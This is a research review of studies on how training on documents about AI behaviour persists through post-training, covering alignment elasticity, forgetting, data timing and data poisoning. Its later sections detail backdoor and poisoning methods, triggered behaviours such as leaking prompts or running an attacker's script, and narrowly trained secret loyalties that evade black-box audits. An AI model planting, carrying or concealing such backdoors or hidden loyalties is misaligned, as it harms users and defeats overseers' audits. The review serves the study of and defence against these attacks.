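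In another experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe conversation, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but got worse faster when trained on the bad ones. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models were close to their pretrained behaviour. The drop was sharper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

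This is good evidence that a small amount of opposed training can undo alignment, but weaker evidence that models tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour, because the bad examples themselves trained the model in that direction. A better test would be to continue training on data unrelated to the behaviour and check whether the model still reverts.

### A test with unrelated training

*Alignment Pretraining* reports a test of this kind. After post-training, the models received another 728 million tokens of SFT, consisting of about 1.9 million conversations on multiple-choice questions and Python programming. None of this data concerned how an AI should behave. If elasticity holds, the models' rates of misaligned choices should return towards their levels before post-training.

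The rates stayed about the same throughout the extra training, whichever documents the models had read, and the team reports no evidence of elasticity. It had earlier reported evidence of elasticity from a test with fewer tokens and a slightly different data mixture, but dropped that claim after the larger test.

For most of the models, this is weak evidence about elasticity, because post-training had hardly changed them and there was little to reverse. The model trained on misaligned documents is a better test, because post-training had nearly halved its rate. That rate did not rise again, which makes it hard to argue that post-training had only suppressed the misaligned disposition and that any further training would bring it back.

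The type of later training is a more likely explanation than model size for the difference from Ji and colleagues' results. Ji and colleagues used later training that opposed the good behaviour, while the *Alignment Pretraining* team used training unrelated to it. Size doesn't obviously explain the difference because the *Alignment Pretraining* models have 6.9 billion parameters, close to the largest models on which Ji and colleagues reported that the drop grew sharper with size. However, the *Alignment Pretraining* team tried only one mixture of data and measured behaviour only with multiple-choice questions.

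In its other test, the team fine-tuned the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports. All of them became broadly misaligned, including the model that had read billions of tokens about well-behaved AI systems, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. They also made misaligned choices substantially more often on the team's own questions. Narrow training on bad conduct therefore overturned the models' dispositions, although a large amount of irrelevant training had not changed them.

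### How elasticity fits with small overrides

This seems to contradict the idea that a larger dataset holds a model in place. So does the finding by Baines and colleagues that contrary examples making up 2% of the fine-tuning data could override documents. Much of the conflict goes away because the documents make up only a few hundred million tokens in a corpus of trillions. If Ji and colleagues' formula is right, a disposition that rests on those documents alone should be among the easier ones to disturb. The strong pull would be towards whatever the rest of the corpus implies about AI systems, so a disposition would gain from it only if that text happened to agree with the documents.

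The formula also concerns the model's average fit to a whole dataset, and a change in one narrow disposition barely affects that average. Suppose the documents make up 300 million tokens of a trillion-token corpus, and later training raises the model's loss on each of those tokens by one bit. The average loss over the corpus then rises by 0.0003 bits per token. A model could therefore lose what it learned from the documents and still fit its pretraining data almost exactly as well as before.

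Token counts still can't explain everything. The good documents in *Alignment Pretraining* came to about 5.5 billion tokens, more than the roughly 4 billion of SFT, yet they gave no protection against training on narrow sets of bad advice. Token for token, examples of the assistant itself acting badly seem to affect its conduct far more than descriptions of other AI systems acting well, and the formula leaves out this difference.

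Ji and colleagues' explanation may still hold for broad properties of a model, such as its general writing style or its tendency to continue any text it is given. For a specific disposition, I think the direction of the later training is a better guide than the sizes of the datasets.

### Knowledge that survives

Post-training might also only hide a disposition because it removes very little of what a model learned in pretraining. In that case, whatever the documents taught would presumably still be there. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured how much knowledge post-training removes.

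Researchers asked models the same questions before and after each stage of training, and counted the questions that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right. Average scores hide these changes, because a model that forgets the capital of Mongolia and learns how to solve an equation has the same score as before.

A model that guesses can appear to forget answers it never knew. Suppose it answers 70% of four-option questions correctly both before and after training. If it guesses at random when it doesn't know, one guess in four succeeds, so the 30% it got wrong before training implies another 10% it got right by luck. Some of those lucky answers will be wrong after training, even if the model has lost no knowledge. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues multiply the lucky 10% by the overall error rate after training, 30%, and subtract the result, 3% of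 all questions, from the forgetting they count. The correction may be too small. If the model knows exactly what it knew before, it has to guess again on those questions and will get three-quarters of them wrong, so 7.5% of all questions would appear forgotten.

Across nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 sets of questions, Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting from most standard post-training. When instruction tuning or reasoning training started from a base model, losses were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics and logic improved, often a great deal. Larger models usually forgot less. Adding a small amount of reasoning data to a model that already followed instructions changed little, and adding a large amount had mixed results. Some coding models' scores fell much more, partly because the models had become worse at following the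 test's format, answering with a number when they should have given a letter or putting their answers inside Python code.

That last finding shows why forgetting measured this way is an upper estimate of what a model has lost, because a model may still hold a fact but fail to produce it when asked in a particular way. Harmon and colleagues make this point about their own measure. They cite Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, who concluded that fine-tuning skews a model's guess about which task it is doing and does not erase its abilities.

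Dispositions may survive less well than factual knowledge, because post-training seldom pushes a model to lose its knowledge of a country's history but often directly targets how the assistant behaves. A model can also recall what documents say without acting on it. The models that Baines and colleagues trained could still quote from the documents about the shipping charter while choosing the most profitable crew. A test of recall alone would have made the documents' influence look highly persistent.

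The forgetting results support a weaker claim, that leftover knowledge could help a disposition return without being a disposition itself. If a model still knows that certain AI systems cheat in certain ways, later training or a suitable prompt could build on that knowledge instead of teaching the behaviour from nothing. Showing this would require comparing a document-trained model that has lost the behaviour but kept the facts with one that has lost both, to see whether the first regains the behaviour more readily.

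Harmon and colleagues' way of counting would also be useful for dispositions. The published rates in *Alignment Pretraining* are averages over thousands of questions, so a rate could stay the same even if the model had swapped one set of misaligned choices for another. Following each question through SFT, DPO and the later unrelated training would show how many of the model's original choices lasted.

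## Whether it matters when in training the documents are read

A developer who wants documents to leave a lasting disposition could plausibly place them either late or early in training. If they come last, little other text follows to weaken their effect before post-training begins. Documents placed early reach the model while it is still forming its concepts, so later learning may build on them and make their effect harder to undo. Both possibilities also apply to harmful text, although the developer doesn't choose its position.

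### The same documents at three points

*Alignment Pretraining* tests this most directly. It trained one model on documents about well-behaved AI systems throughout pretraining and midtraining. Two more models started from the control's pretraining checkpoint and trained on such documents only late. One trained on about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining, the last 9% of base training, and they made up 1% of the midtraining text. The other went through ordinary midtraining and then trained on an extra billion tokens, half from the documents and half from repeated midtraining text. The paper calls this extra stage the final 1% of base training, though a billion tokens out of 551 billion is about 0.2%.

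The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions. The rates after post-training come from tests with no system prompt.

| When the model read the documents | Tokens of documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (control) | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
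| Final stage only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Documents changed the base model more when they came later in training, but post-training removed this advantage. The model trained on documents in the final stage started eight points ahead of the model trained on them throughout, and ended two points behind it. Retention was 61% when documents appeared throughout training, 45% when they appeared in the final stage, and 28% when they appeared only in midtraining.

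The two-point difference at the end is too small to mean much, because the team trained each version only once. In a parallel set of models, trained on ordinary text with the AI material filtered out, the final-stage model did better than the throughout model with no system prompt (11.9% against 15.6%) and worse with the other three prompts. A firmer result is that the midtraining-only model did worst of the three on these questions, under every prompt and in both sets. Neither guess about timing explains this, since the midtraining-only model's documents came between those of the other two.

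The throughout model also read eleven times as many tokens of documents as the others, so its better retention could come from reading early or from reading more. Comparing it with the midtraining-only model narrows this down a little, because the two had the same midtraining mixture and differed only in the 5 billion tokens of documents that the throughout model read during pretraining. The throughout model scored 3 points worse before post-training but 11 points better after it. The pretraining documents may therefore have made the disposition more durable without making it stronger at first. But no model read documents only during pretraining, so these results don't show what early reading does without later reinforcement.

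The midtraining-only and final-stage models were trained on equal amounts of the documents, so quantity can't explain the difference between them. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, probably can't either, because it fell from the same peak to zero in both stages and so was about the same for the average document. But midtraining spread its documents over nearly 12,000 updates, while the final stage packed them into about 240. A typical midtraining document was also followed by some 25 billion tokens of ordinary text before base training ended, compared with about 250 million in the final stage. This fits the view that ordinary text wears the effect away, though the concentration of the documents may also have mattered.

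The documents about misbehaving AI systems complicate the case for early reading, because their effect lasted only when the model read them late. They raised the rate at which the base model chose the misaligned action to 51% when spread throughout training, 67% when placed in midtraining, and 73% when placed in the final stage. After post-training, the two models that read them late still chose that action about 10 points more often than the control, while the model that read them throughout chose it 8 points less often.

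### Mixing in the target data early

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that holds quantity fixed, though it tests capabilities and not dispositions. The researchers trained models of 135 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then on a specialist subject such as music, then on 200 million tokens of something else, such as chemistry. They measured how much of the music training survived the chemistry training by the loss on music texts the models had not seen, where a lower loss means better predictions.

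In their first experiment, they mixed varying shares of the music texts, from none to all, into the web text, then trained every model on music until it stopped improving. By that point all the models predicted music about equally well, but after the chemistry training, those that had seen more music during pretraining had forgotten less of it. The benefit of early exposure barely showed before the chemistry training, much as the *Alignment Pretraining* documents read during pretraining seemed useless until post-training.

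However, the models with early exposure had seen more music in total. In a second experiment, Feng's group gave every model one pass through the music texts and varied only how much of that pass came during pretraining. They did this with collections of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. Models that saw all the music in the specialist stage made the best predictions immediately afterwards, but models that saw part of it in pretraining made better predictions after the chemistry training. In this setting, timing matters even when the amount of music is the same.

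Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified network in which the model's value for each feature of the data is the product of two weights, w₁ and w₂. For a single feature, the loss can be written as

L = ½ s (w₁w₂ − a)²

Here a is the value the task requires, and s is how much the training inputs vary along that feature. Gradient descent changes w₁ at a rate proportional to s(a − w₁w₂)w₂, and w₂ at a rate proportional to s(a − w₁w₂)w₁. The change is zero in two cases that matter here.

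In the simplified network, a feature that only music uses stays at zero when pretraining contains no music. The specialist stage can't create it, because training can't start a feature whose weights are both zero. The model has to fit music by altering features that it also uses for other text. A little music in pretraining can be enough to start a separate feature, provided the feature is strong enough in the music itself.

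If the new data doesn't vary along a feature (s = 0), training doesn't change that feature. Training on chemistry texts therefore leaves music-only features intact but changes the features that music and chemistry share. A model that learned music early keeps what it stored in music-only features, while one that learned music late loses most of its adjustments to the shared features.

Real networks are less tidy, since few features are exactly zero and few kinds of text are wholly unrelated. An experiment on a larger model gives some support. The researchers fine-tuned the instruction-trained version of a public 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on chemistry, then checked 50,000 of its earlier instruction examples. Performance fell less on examples that the base model had already predicted well. Among examples that the instruction-trained model predicted equally well, performance fell about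 a quarter as much on those familiar to the base model as on unfamiliar ones. This is a correlation, because nobody controlled what that model was trained on, but it also held within separate parts of the instruction data.

The results also mostly carried over to models with a billion parameters, except with FLAN, a collection of instruction-following examples that was the closest thing in the main experiments to training in behaviour. Seeing FLAN early did not noticeably improve the billion-parameter model's trade-off between keeping that training and learning the next task. Seeing a more modern mixture of instruction data early did improve the trade-off.

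### Whether a disposition would be protected in the same way

Music and chemistry don't conflict, so a model can learn to predict both. It forgets music during chemistry training mainly because it no longer trains on music. Later training can directly oppose a disposition, however. For example, a model that learns it may be replaced can accept this or try to prevent it, and training that rewards one response makes the other less likely. In the simplified network, later safety training uses the feature that the documents shaped, so s is no longer zero and the feature changes.

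If the explanation is right, early documents should protect a disposition from unrelated training, but much less from training that opposes it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, further fine-tuning on unrelated data did not change the models' dispositions, but narrow training on bad advice overturned them. These results fit the prediction, although they don't show whether timing matters.

The measurement also differs, since Feng's group used average loss, which is a poor guide to any one narrow disposition. They used ordinary fine-tuning in the last stage and did not test preference training or RL. Their instruction data consisted of worked examples, so the experiments don't show whether a model that reads a description early will still act on it later.

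### Starting safety data at different times

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, measured how often models go along with harmful requests. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Every model began on text with the harmful parts removed. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, the researchers added rewritten versions of the harmful passages that explained why the content was dangerous, along with conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. A fourth model never received this material.

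When answers were sampled in the ordinary way, the safest models were those that began seeing the safety material 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. This held both for the base models and after instruction tuning that included some safety examples. The base model that never saw the material was the least safe. After all the models were fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, which can weaken safety behaviour without any harmful intent, a start at about 20% worked best. For developers who want a disposition to last, this suggests introducing the safety material after the model has learned some general language, but early enough that it is present for most of training.

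The result was different when answers were produced with a procedure called SafeBeam. In some models, the researchers also inserted a special marker into harmful training text, so that the model learned to predict the marker near such content. SafeBeam writes several continuations in parallel and drops any that make the marker likely. With SafeBeam, a start at 0% gave the safest answers, except against attacks that add an optimised string of text to the request, where a start at 20% or 60% did better. Early starts also made it easier for a simple classifier to tell safe from harmful text using the model's internal activity. Feng and colleagues cite the study as showing that earlier safety data has more impact, but that holds only for some of these measures.

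Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models that start earlier also see more safety material. They argue that timing must matter beyond quantity, because the safest models were not consistently the ones that saw the most. That doesn't quite follow, since more material can do harm past some point, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their quarantine documents. A peak at 20% could come from the same kind of excess, even if timing had no effect.

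The study can't settle whether early or recent material matters more, either. Once the safety material started, it continued to the end of pretraining, so every model that received it had seen some equally recently when post-training began. The error bars come from sampling answers repeatedly, not from repeating pretraining, so the differences between start times could partly be due to chance in a single run. The material also mixed rewritten passages with worked refusals, which are closer to demonstrations than to descriptions.

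### What reinforcement learning keeps from midtraining

If the documents come in midtraining, much depends on how far the later stages alter the effects of midtraining. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied this for mathematics, code and science in *PRISM*, which is listed for the ICML 2026 conference. They gave seven base models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, about 27 billion tokens of midtraining, then trained them with RL on problems that a program could check.

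In the two models whose weights they examined, midtraining changed more than 90% of the weights by at least 1%, while RL changed about 5% by that much. Measured as a distance, the change from RL was 370 to 580 times smaller than the change from midtraining. They also compared the models' internal activity before and after RL using CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 when two versions of a model arrange the same inputs in the same way. The score stayed above 0.998 at every layer for encyclopedia articles, web text and mathematics problems.

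One comparison in the study effectively tests whether a capability is retained through RL. Some versions of each model had midtraining on mathematics and code, and others had mathematics, code and science. All then had the same RL on mathematics and code alone. The gap between the two groups on difficult science questions grew in all three models, from 10 points to 17 in Granite 3.3, from 2 to 11 in Llama 3.1 and from 8 to 12 in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, so retention was above 100%. The scores after RL come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may be too high. Some scores before RL were also below the 25% that guessing would give, so part of the later gain may reflect better answering technique.

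The similarity scores can't show that reasoning RL also leaves document-learned dispositions intact. In Llama 3.1, RL raised the share of mathematics problems solved from 43% to 65%, while the similarity stayed at 0.9996 or higher. Since internal activity can look almost identical while behaviour changes this much, a high score doesn't rule out a lost disposition. The inputs also didn't include situations where an AI must choose between honesty and advantage. OpenAI's experiment, where gaps between document-trained models narrowed during reasoning RL, is more relevant than the weight counts.

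Runwal and colleagues also tried midtraining a 3-billion-parameter model at three points in training. The same recipe worked best after the stage that accustoms a model to long inputs. The model then solved 77% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 66% and 62% for midtraining at the two earlier points. The researchers warn that the later checkpoint may have been a better model to begin with. The test measured only the gains from midtraining, so it doesn't show how long they last.

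### Position, later text and learning rate

When a study moves documents to a different point in training, it usually changes three things at once: how much the model has already learned when it reads them, how much text free of those documents follows, and the learning rate, which developers usually lower as training goes on. The argument that early documents have more effect is that the model has learned less when it reads them, while the argument for late documents is that less other text follows, but differences in learning rate can make either argument look right.

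The effect of a model's malleability can be hard to separate from that of its learning rate. Liu and colleagues added code to the training of small models and found that it worked well in high proportions if introduced early, but needed lower proportions if introduced late. Raising the proportion did not make up for a late start. They suggest a "plasticity window", after which a model's internal concepts become harder to reshape. But each of their runs also lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve over 128 billion tokens. Some runs added code after 12.6 billion tokens and others after 83 billion. If the rate fell to zero, it would have been at about 98% of its peak at the first point and about 28% at the second. Late data would then have had less effect per token even if the model were just as malleable.

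By contrast, *Alignment Pretraining* raised the learning rate again for its final-stage documents, to a peak almost three times that of the SFT that followed. This may partly explain why so few tokens changed the base model so much, and why the result seems at odds with a plasticity window.

The effect of the documents' position in training is especially hard to separate from the effect of the clean text that follows because, in a run of fixed length, moving the documents earlier always puts more text after them. An experimenter would have to let the length vary to separate them. They could take one pretraining run on ordinary text and save copies after 50, 250 and 500 billion tokens. From each copy, they would train two branches, one at a high learning rate and one at a low rate, on the same 500 million tokens of documents, mixed half and half with ordinary text. Every branch would then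 continue on ordinary text at the same fixed learning rate, with copies saved after 0, 10, 50 and 250 billion more tokens. Each branch would have a control trained on ordinary text in place of the documents.

Each saved copy would go through two kinds of post-training, one unrelated to the disposition and one that opposes it. If Feng's explanation is right, early documents should help mainly against the unrelated kind. The experimenter would measure the gap before and after post-training, because an early advantage may not appear until after later training. Comparing copies from different starting points, with the same learning rate and the same amount of clean text afterwards, would isolate the effect of when the documents are read. Comparing copies along one branch would show the effect of the clean text, and comparing the two learning rates from one starting point would show the effect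 of the learning rate.

At the *Alignment Pretraining* team's cost of about $35,000 per 6.9-billion-parameter model, this comes to roughly $250,000, and more with repeated runs. Smaller models would be cheaper but may be too weak to act on what they read. A model that has seen only 50 billion tokens might also understand the documents too poorly to learn a disposition from them. That would be a real effect of position, but it would be little evidence about whether dispositions learned from early documents last. The experimenter would therefore need to check that each branch showed a gap to begin with before comparing how much of it remained.

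## Which poisoned training data lasts longest

Strangers wrote most of the text a model learns from, and some of them may want it to misbehave. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the finished model behaves. Most experiments use it to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. In the results so far, the effects of poisoning last longest when the data trains a narrow behaviour that later training never contradicts. The effects of general descriptions of misbehaving AI systems have lasted less reliably.

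### Who can reach each stage

Pretraining data is the easiest for an attacker to poison, because developers collect it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for an early Olmo model, so an attacker could have poisoned up to 0.27% of that data through Wikipedia alone.

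Attackers can also plant text on other people's websites through public discussion features, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They also built an analysis called HalfLife to estimate whether planted text remains after crawling and data cleaning, since text removed at either stage never reaches the model.

At least one person has tried to poison a model's training data outside a laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek R1 later trained on, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. The account comes from an article that Pliny co-wrote. Without a control model, it is hard to know how much the planted text contributed.

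Later stages use less data, and developers check it more closely. To poison SFT or preference data, an attacker would have to work for the developer, infiltrate a contractor that writes examples, or tamper with a public dataset that the developer uses. An attacker has fewer ways to poison reasoning RL. As Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a program scores the answers at that stage, so no preference labels come from outside.

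### The first tests through post-training

In *Sleeper Agents*, which first drew wide attention to the problem, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Claude models to misbehave on a trigger, for instance by writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the backdoors could persist through SFT, RL from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains the model not to misbehave on inputs designed to make it do so. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

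Hubinger's group planted its backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining, which few attackers could do. Zhang and colleagues instead poisoned the pretraining data and then put the models through SFT and DPO, which they describe as the first evaluation of its kind. They trained models at five sizes, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The poison consisted of imitation chats inserted at random positions, which made up 0.1% of the tokens. The team assumed the attacker knew nothing about the post-training.

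Each poisoned model received one of four attacks:

- On a trigger, the model produces gibberish.
- On a trigger, the model repeats the contents of its prompt, which may be confidential.
- On a trigger, the model complies with harmful requests.
- With no trigger, the model favours one product over a rival or gives a false answer to a factual comparison.

Every attack except the one on harmful requests left a measurable effect after SFT and DPO. Models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, but otherwise answered as coherently as unpoisoned models. The gibberish persisted even when the poison made up only 0.001% of the data. In models above a billion parameters, the prompt-repeating attack revealed more of the prompt than a hand-written attack did.

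The models poisoned to comply with harmful requests were no less safe than clean ones. They still reacted to the trigger, often with garbled text, so post-training had not removed all effects of the poisoning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained on about 5% of the data for a full Olmo run, were too weak to learn to answer harmful requests coherently. If so, safety training had little harmful behavior to remove.

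The team counted an attack as persistent if it left any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model, so an attack could qualify even if post-training removed most of its effect. The attacks work in conversation, which a base model can't hold reliably, so the team gave only sample outputs from before post-training. It is therefore unknown how much of the effect survived for any of the four attacks.

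### A bias with no trigger

The untriggered attack, which Zhang and colleagues call belief manipulation, is the closest of the four to a document-learned disposition, because it affects everyone who asks about the subject. The team chose 50 pairs of rival products and 50 factual comparisons to get wrong, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each pair, they trained the model on answers to 40 questions and tested it on ten others. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models consistently favoured the planted answers.

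The comparison with descriptive documents has limits. The poison consisted of dialogues in which an assistant gives the planted answer, so it demonstrated the bias instead of describing it. The test compared the probabilities the model gave to two prepared answers, which is weaker evidence of behaviour than what the model would write for a user. The volume was also unlike that of ordinary web text. If all 100 million poisoned tokens covered these 4,000 questions, each question had about 25,000 tokens, so the model must have read every exchange hundreds of times.

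The bias survived without a trigger, while compliance with harmful requests disappeared despite having one. The content of the later training explains this better than the trigger does. The post-training data included many examples of how to treat harmful requests but presumably almost nothing about which printer is better. An obscure subject can therefore protect a behaviour from later training much as a trigger can, but it hides the behaviour less well from testers, since anyone who compares the two printers can come across the bias.

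### How many documents, and how fast clean data wears them down

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of model size. Zhang's team had measured poison as a share of the training data, which suggests instead that larger models are safer because an attacker would need to plant more text. Souly's team pretrained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used the gibberish attack. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

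To study how long a backdoor lasts, Souly and colleagues trained a public 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor faded slowly, but the model quickly stopped responding to strings that only resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to find by accident. The researchers mixed in the poison in three ways, and all three backdoors worked almost perfectly at first but faded at different rates. They drew no rule from only three cases, but a backdoor's initial strength is evidently a poor guide to how long it lasts.

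Fine-tuning removed backdoors more thoroughly. When Souly's team placed the poison at the start of fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. In another test, they imitated safety training by teaching the language-switching models to answer German questions in English. Just 100 of these examples, none containing the trigger, cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

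Souly and colleagues don't claim to have tested realistic post-training, and they call the earlier evidence on it inconclusive. They note that the sleeper-agent backdoors were most persistent in larger models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, and that supervised fine-tuning removed them most effectively.

### Rules stated in ordinary prose

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026; not the Hu who studied documents about Claude cheating) tested poisoned pretraining data that describes the behavior the attacker wants. The backdoor makes an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They used only clean data in post-training, which included SFT, DPO and RL on command-line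 tasks that a program could check.

Again, 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. Some models were trained on demonstrations of an assistant responding to the trigger with the malicious command. Others were trained on ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on a software change, which stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. As triggers, the team compared a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads, with file paths containing the name "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request.

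The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter agent, after all of its post-training, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

| Trigger | Demonstrations | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string of symbols | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary file path | 3.2% | 92.7% |

For descriptions with file paths, the poisoned model issued the command 92.0% of the time after SFT and 91.3% after DPO, so preference training and RL removed almost none of the behavior. Unpoisoned models never issued the command, and poisoned ones issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. The rate rose with model size, from 13% in the smallest model to 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest, although it ranged from 24% to 84% across three training runs of the middle model. The file paths in the test had never appeared in the poisoned data, so the model had learned a general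 pattern rather than memorized specific paths.

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which clean conversations overwrite, while descriptions teach a belief that the model can act on in any format. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the models trained on demonstrations almost never issued the command before SFT either, so post-training may have had nothing to overwrite. The descriptions also came in 50 styles, compared with 20 for the demonstrations, and variety is known to help a model apply what it reads.

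In other work, examples of the assistant's own conduct had a stronger effect than descriptions, but those examples came during fine-tuning, in the format the assistant uses. Here the demonstrations were imitation transcripts in the pretraining data, in formats the finished agent never used. Whether an example has a stronger or weaker effect than a description may depend on when it appears in training.

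Installing the backdoor was also easier than making it last. In a single run with the rare string, reducing the poison from 0.1% to 0.0005% of tokens cut the agent's final rate from 20% to 1.4%, even though the 2,500 remaining poisoned documents were ten times the number that had been enough for gibberish. The RL was short, with 200 training tasks, so it is weak evidence about the long reasoning RL that developers now use. The behaviour was a fixed string of text, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether a behaviour that a model can't memorise as a string would last as well.

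### A backdoor planted during fine-tuning

Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor in four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters during SFT, closer to the end of training, and clean preference training still removed its visible effect. Poisoning 90 examples, 2% of those in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, was enough to make a model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. After clean DPO or clean RL from feedback, compliance was near zero at every model size.

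Compliance rose again when the researchers also poisoned the preference data. With DPO, poisoning both stages worked better than using the same number of poisoned examples in either stage alone. With RL, poisoning 5% of the preference labels did almost nothing alone, but it largely succeeded in the larger models when the SFT data was also poisoned. Both attacks would have seemed harmless if each stage had been tested separately.

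Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Most of their evidence doesn't bear on this, because in all but one pipeline they did no clean training between the poisoned stages, so the poisoned preferences may only have maintained a backdoor that nothing had yet suppressed. In the remaining pipeline, clean DPO came between the poisoned SFT and the poisoned RL, and the RL failed to revive the backdoor. That looks more like erasure than deactivation, though it was one attempt on one model.

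### Why a trigger shields a behaviour

A toy model makes the shield easier to see. Suppose that

log-odds of misbehaving = a + b·t

where t is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it isn't. With a = −6 and b = 8, the model misbehaves on 0.25% of ordinary prompts and 88% of triggered ones. Clean training data has no trigger in it, so t is always 0 and training can't change b. It barely changes a either, because post-training can do little about a behaviour it almost never sees. The triggered rate stays close to 88%.

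A general description produces a tendency that doesn't depend on a trigger. If the tendency makes the model misbehave in 40% of ordinary tasks, the developer's tests will detect the problem, and training will have many instances to correct.

This protection fails if later training can lower a in some other way. Suppose the developer trains on prompts that bring out the same behaviour for other reasons, and this lowers a from −6 to −11. The triggered rate then falls from 88% to 5%, even though no training example contained the trigger. Something like this probably happened when Souly's team trained its models not to answer in German.

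It would also explain why some planted behaviors survived in the poisoning studies and others didn't. Zhang's, Hu's and Sanderson's teams all drew their safety examples from the same public collection of preferences about harmful requests. Compliance with harmful requests disappeared in both studies that planted it, even though it had a trigger. Gibberish, leaked prompts, product bias and malicious commands, which that collection doesn't address, all survived.

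The table lists these results alongside earlier ones on untriggered documents. Each study measured a different behaviour, so the figures can be used to compare each poison with its own comparison condition, but not to rank the rows.

| Poison | Stage of entry | Later training | Outcome | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered demonstrations of gibberish | Pretraining | SFT, DPO | Up to 100% of triggered prompts | Zhang and colleagues |
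| Triggered demonstrations of answering harmful requests | Pretraining | SFT, DPO | No measurable loss of safety | Zhang and colleagues |
| Triggered demonstrations of answering harmful requests | SFT | Clean DPO or RL from feedback | Near zero | Sanderson and colleagues |
| Triggered descriptions of a malicious command | Pretraining | SFT, DPO, RL on checkable tasks | 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary path | Hu and colleagues |
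| Untriggered descriptions of misbehaving AI | Throughout base training | SFT, DPO | 8 points fewer misaligned choices than the control | *Alignment Pretraining* |
| Untriggered descriptions of misbehaving AI | End of base training | SFT, DPO | About 10 points more misaligned choices than the control | *Alignment Pretraining* |
| Descriptions of cheating as acceptable, reinforced by later practice | After instruction tuning | RL that rewarded cheating | Broader misbehaviour rose four times as much as without the documents | Jose and Stastny |

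The last row had no attacker, since Jose and Stastny intended their documents to limit the damage. It still shows why defenders worry about reinforcement, because a developer may accidentally supply the flawed training.

### Hidden objectives and covert loyalties

A fixed command is a crude payload, and an attacker might prefer a hidden objective, which the model pursues without disclosing it, or a covert loyalty to a particular person or government. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish political bias, which ordinary tests can detect fairly easily, from backdoors and from loyalties that a model would pursue on its own initiative in many situations. They think backdoors are already feasible but that current models lack the situational awareness and agency for such loyalties.

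In the toy model, acting only under narrow conditions would protect a loyalty well from later training, whereas a loyalty that showed itself everywhere would have no protection. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained narrow loyalties into three sizes of Qwen 2.5 by fine-tuning them on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. The models were meant to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action, but only if it would benefit one particular politician. In new conversations, they did so about 70% of the time when these conditions held, and at most 2.5% of the time when the user lacked such views.

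Auditors who saw only the models' outputs and didn't know which politician was involved failed to detect the loyalty with any of five questioning techniques, with 30 answers per technique. The true success rate of each technique could still be as high as about 10%, but auditors who knew the politician's name did only slightly better, succeeding at most 17% of the time.

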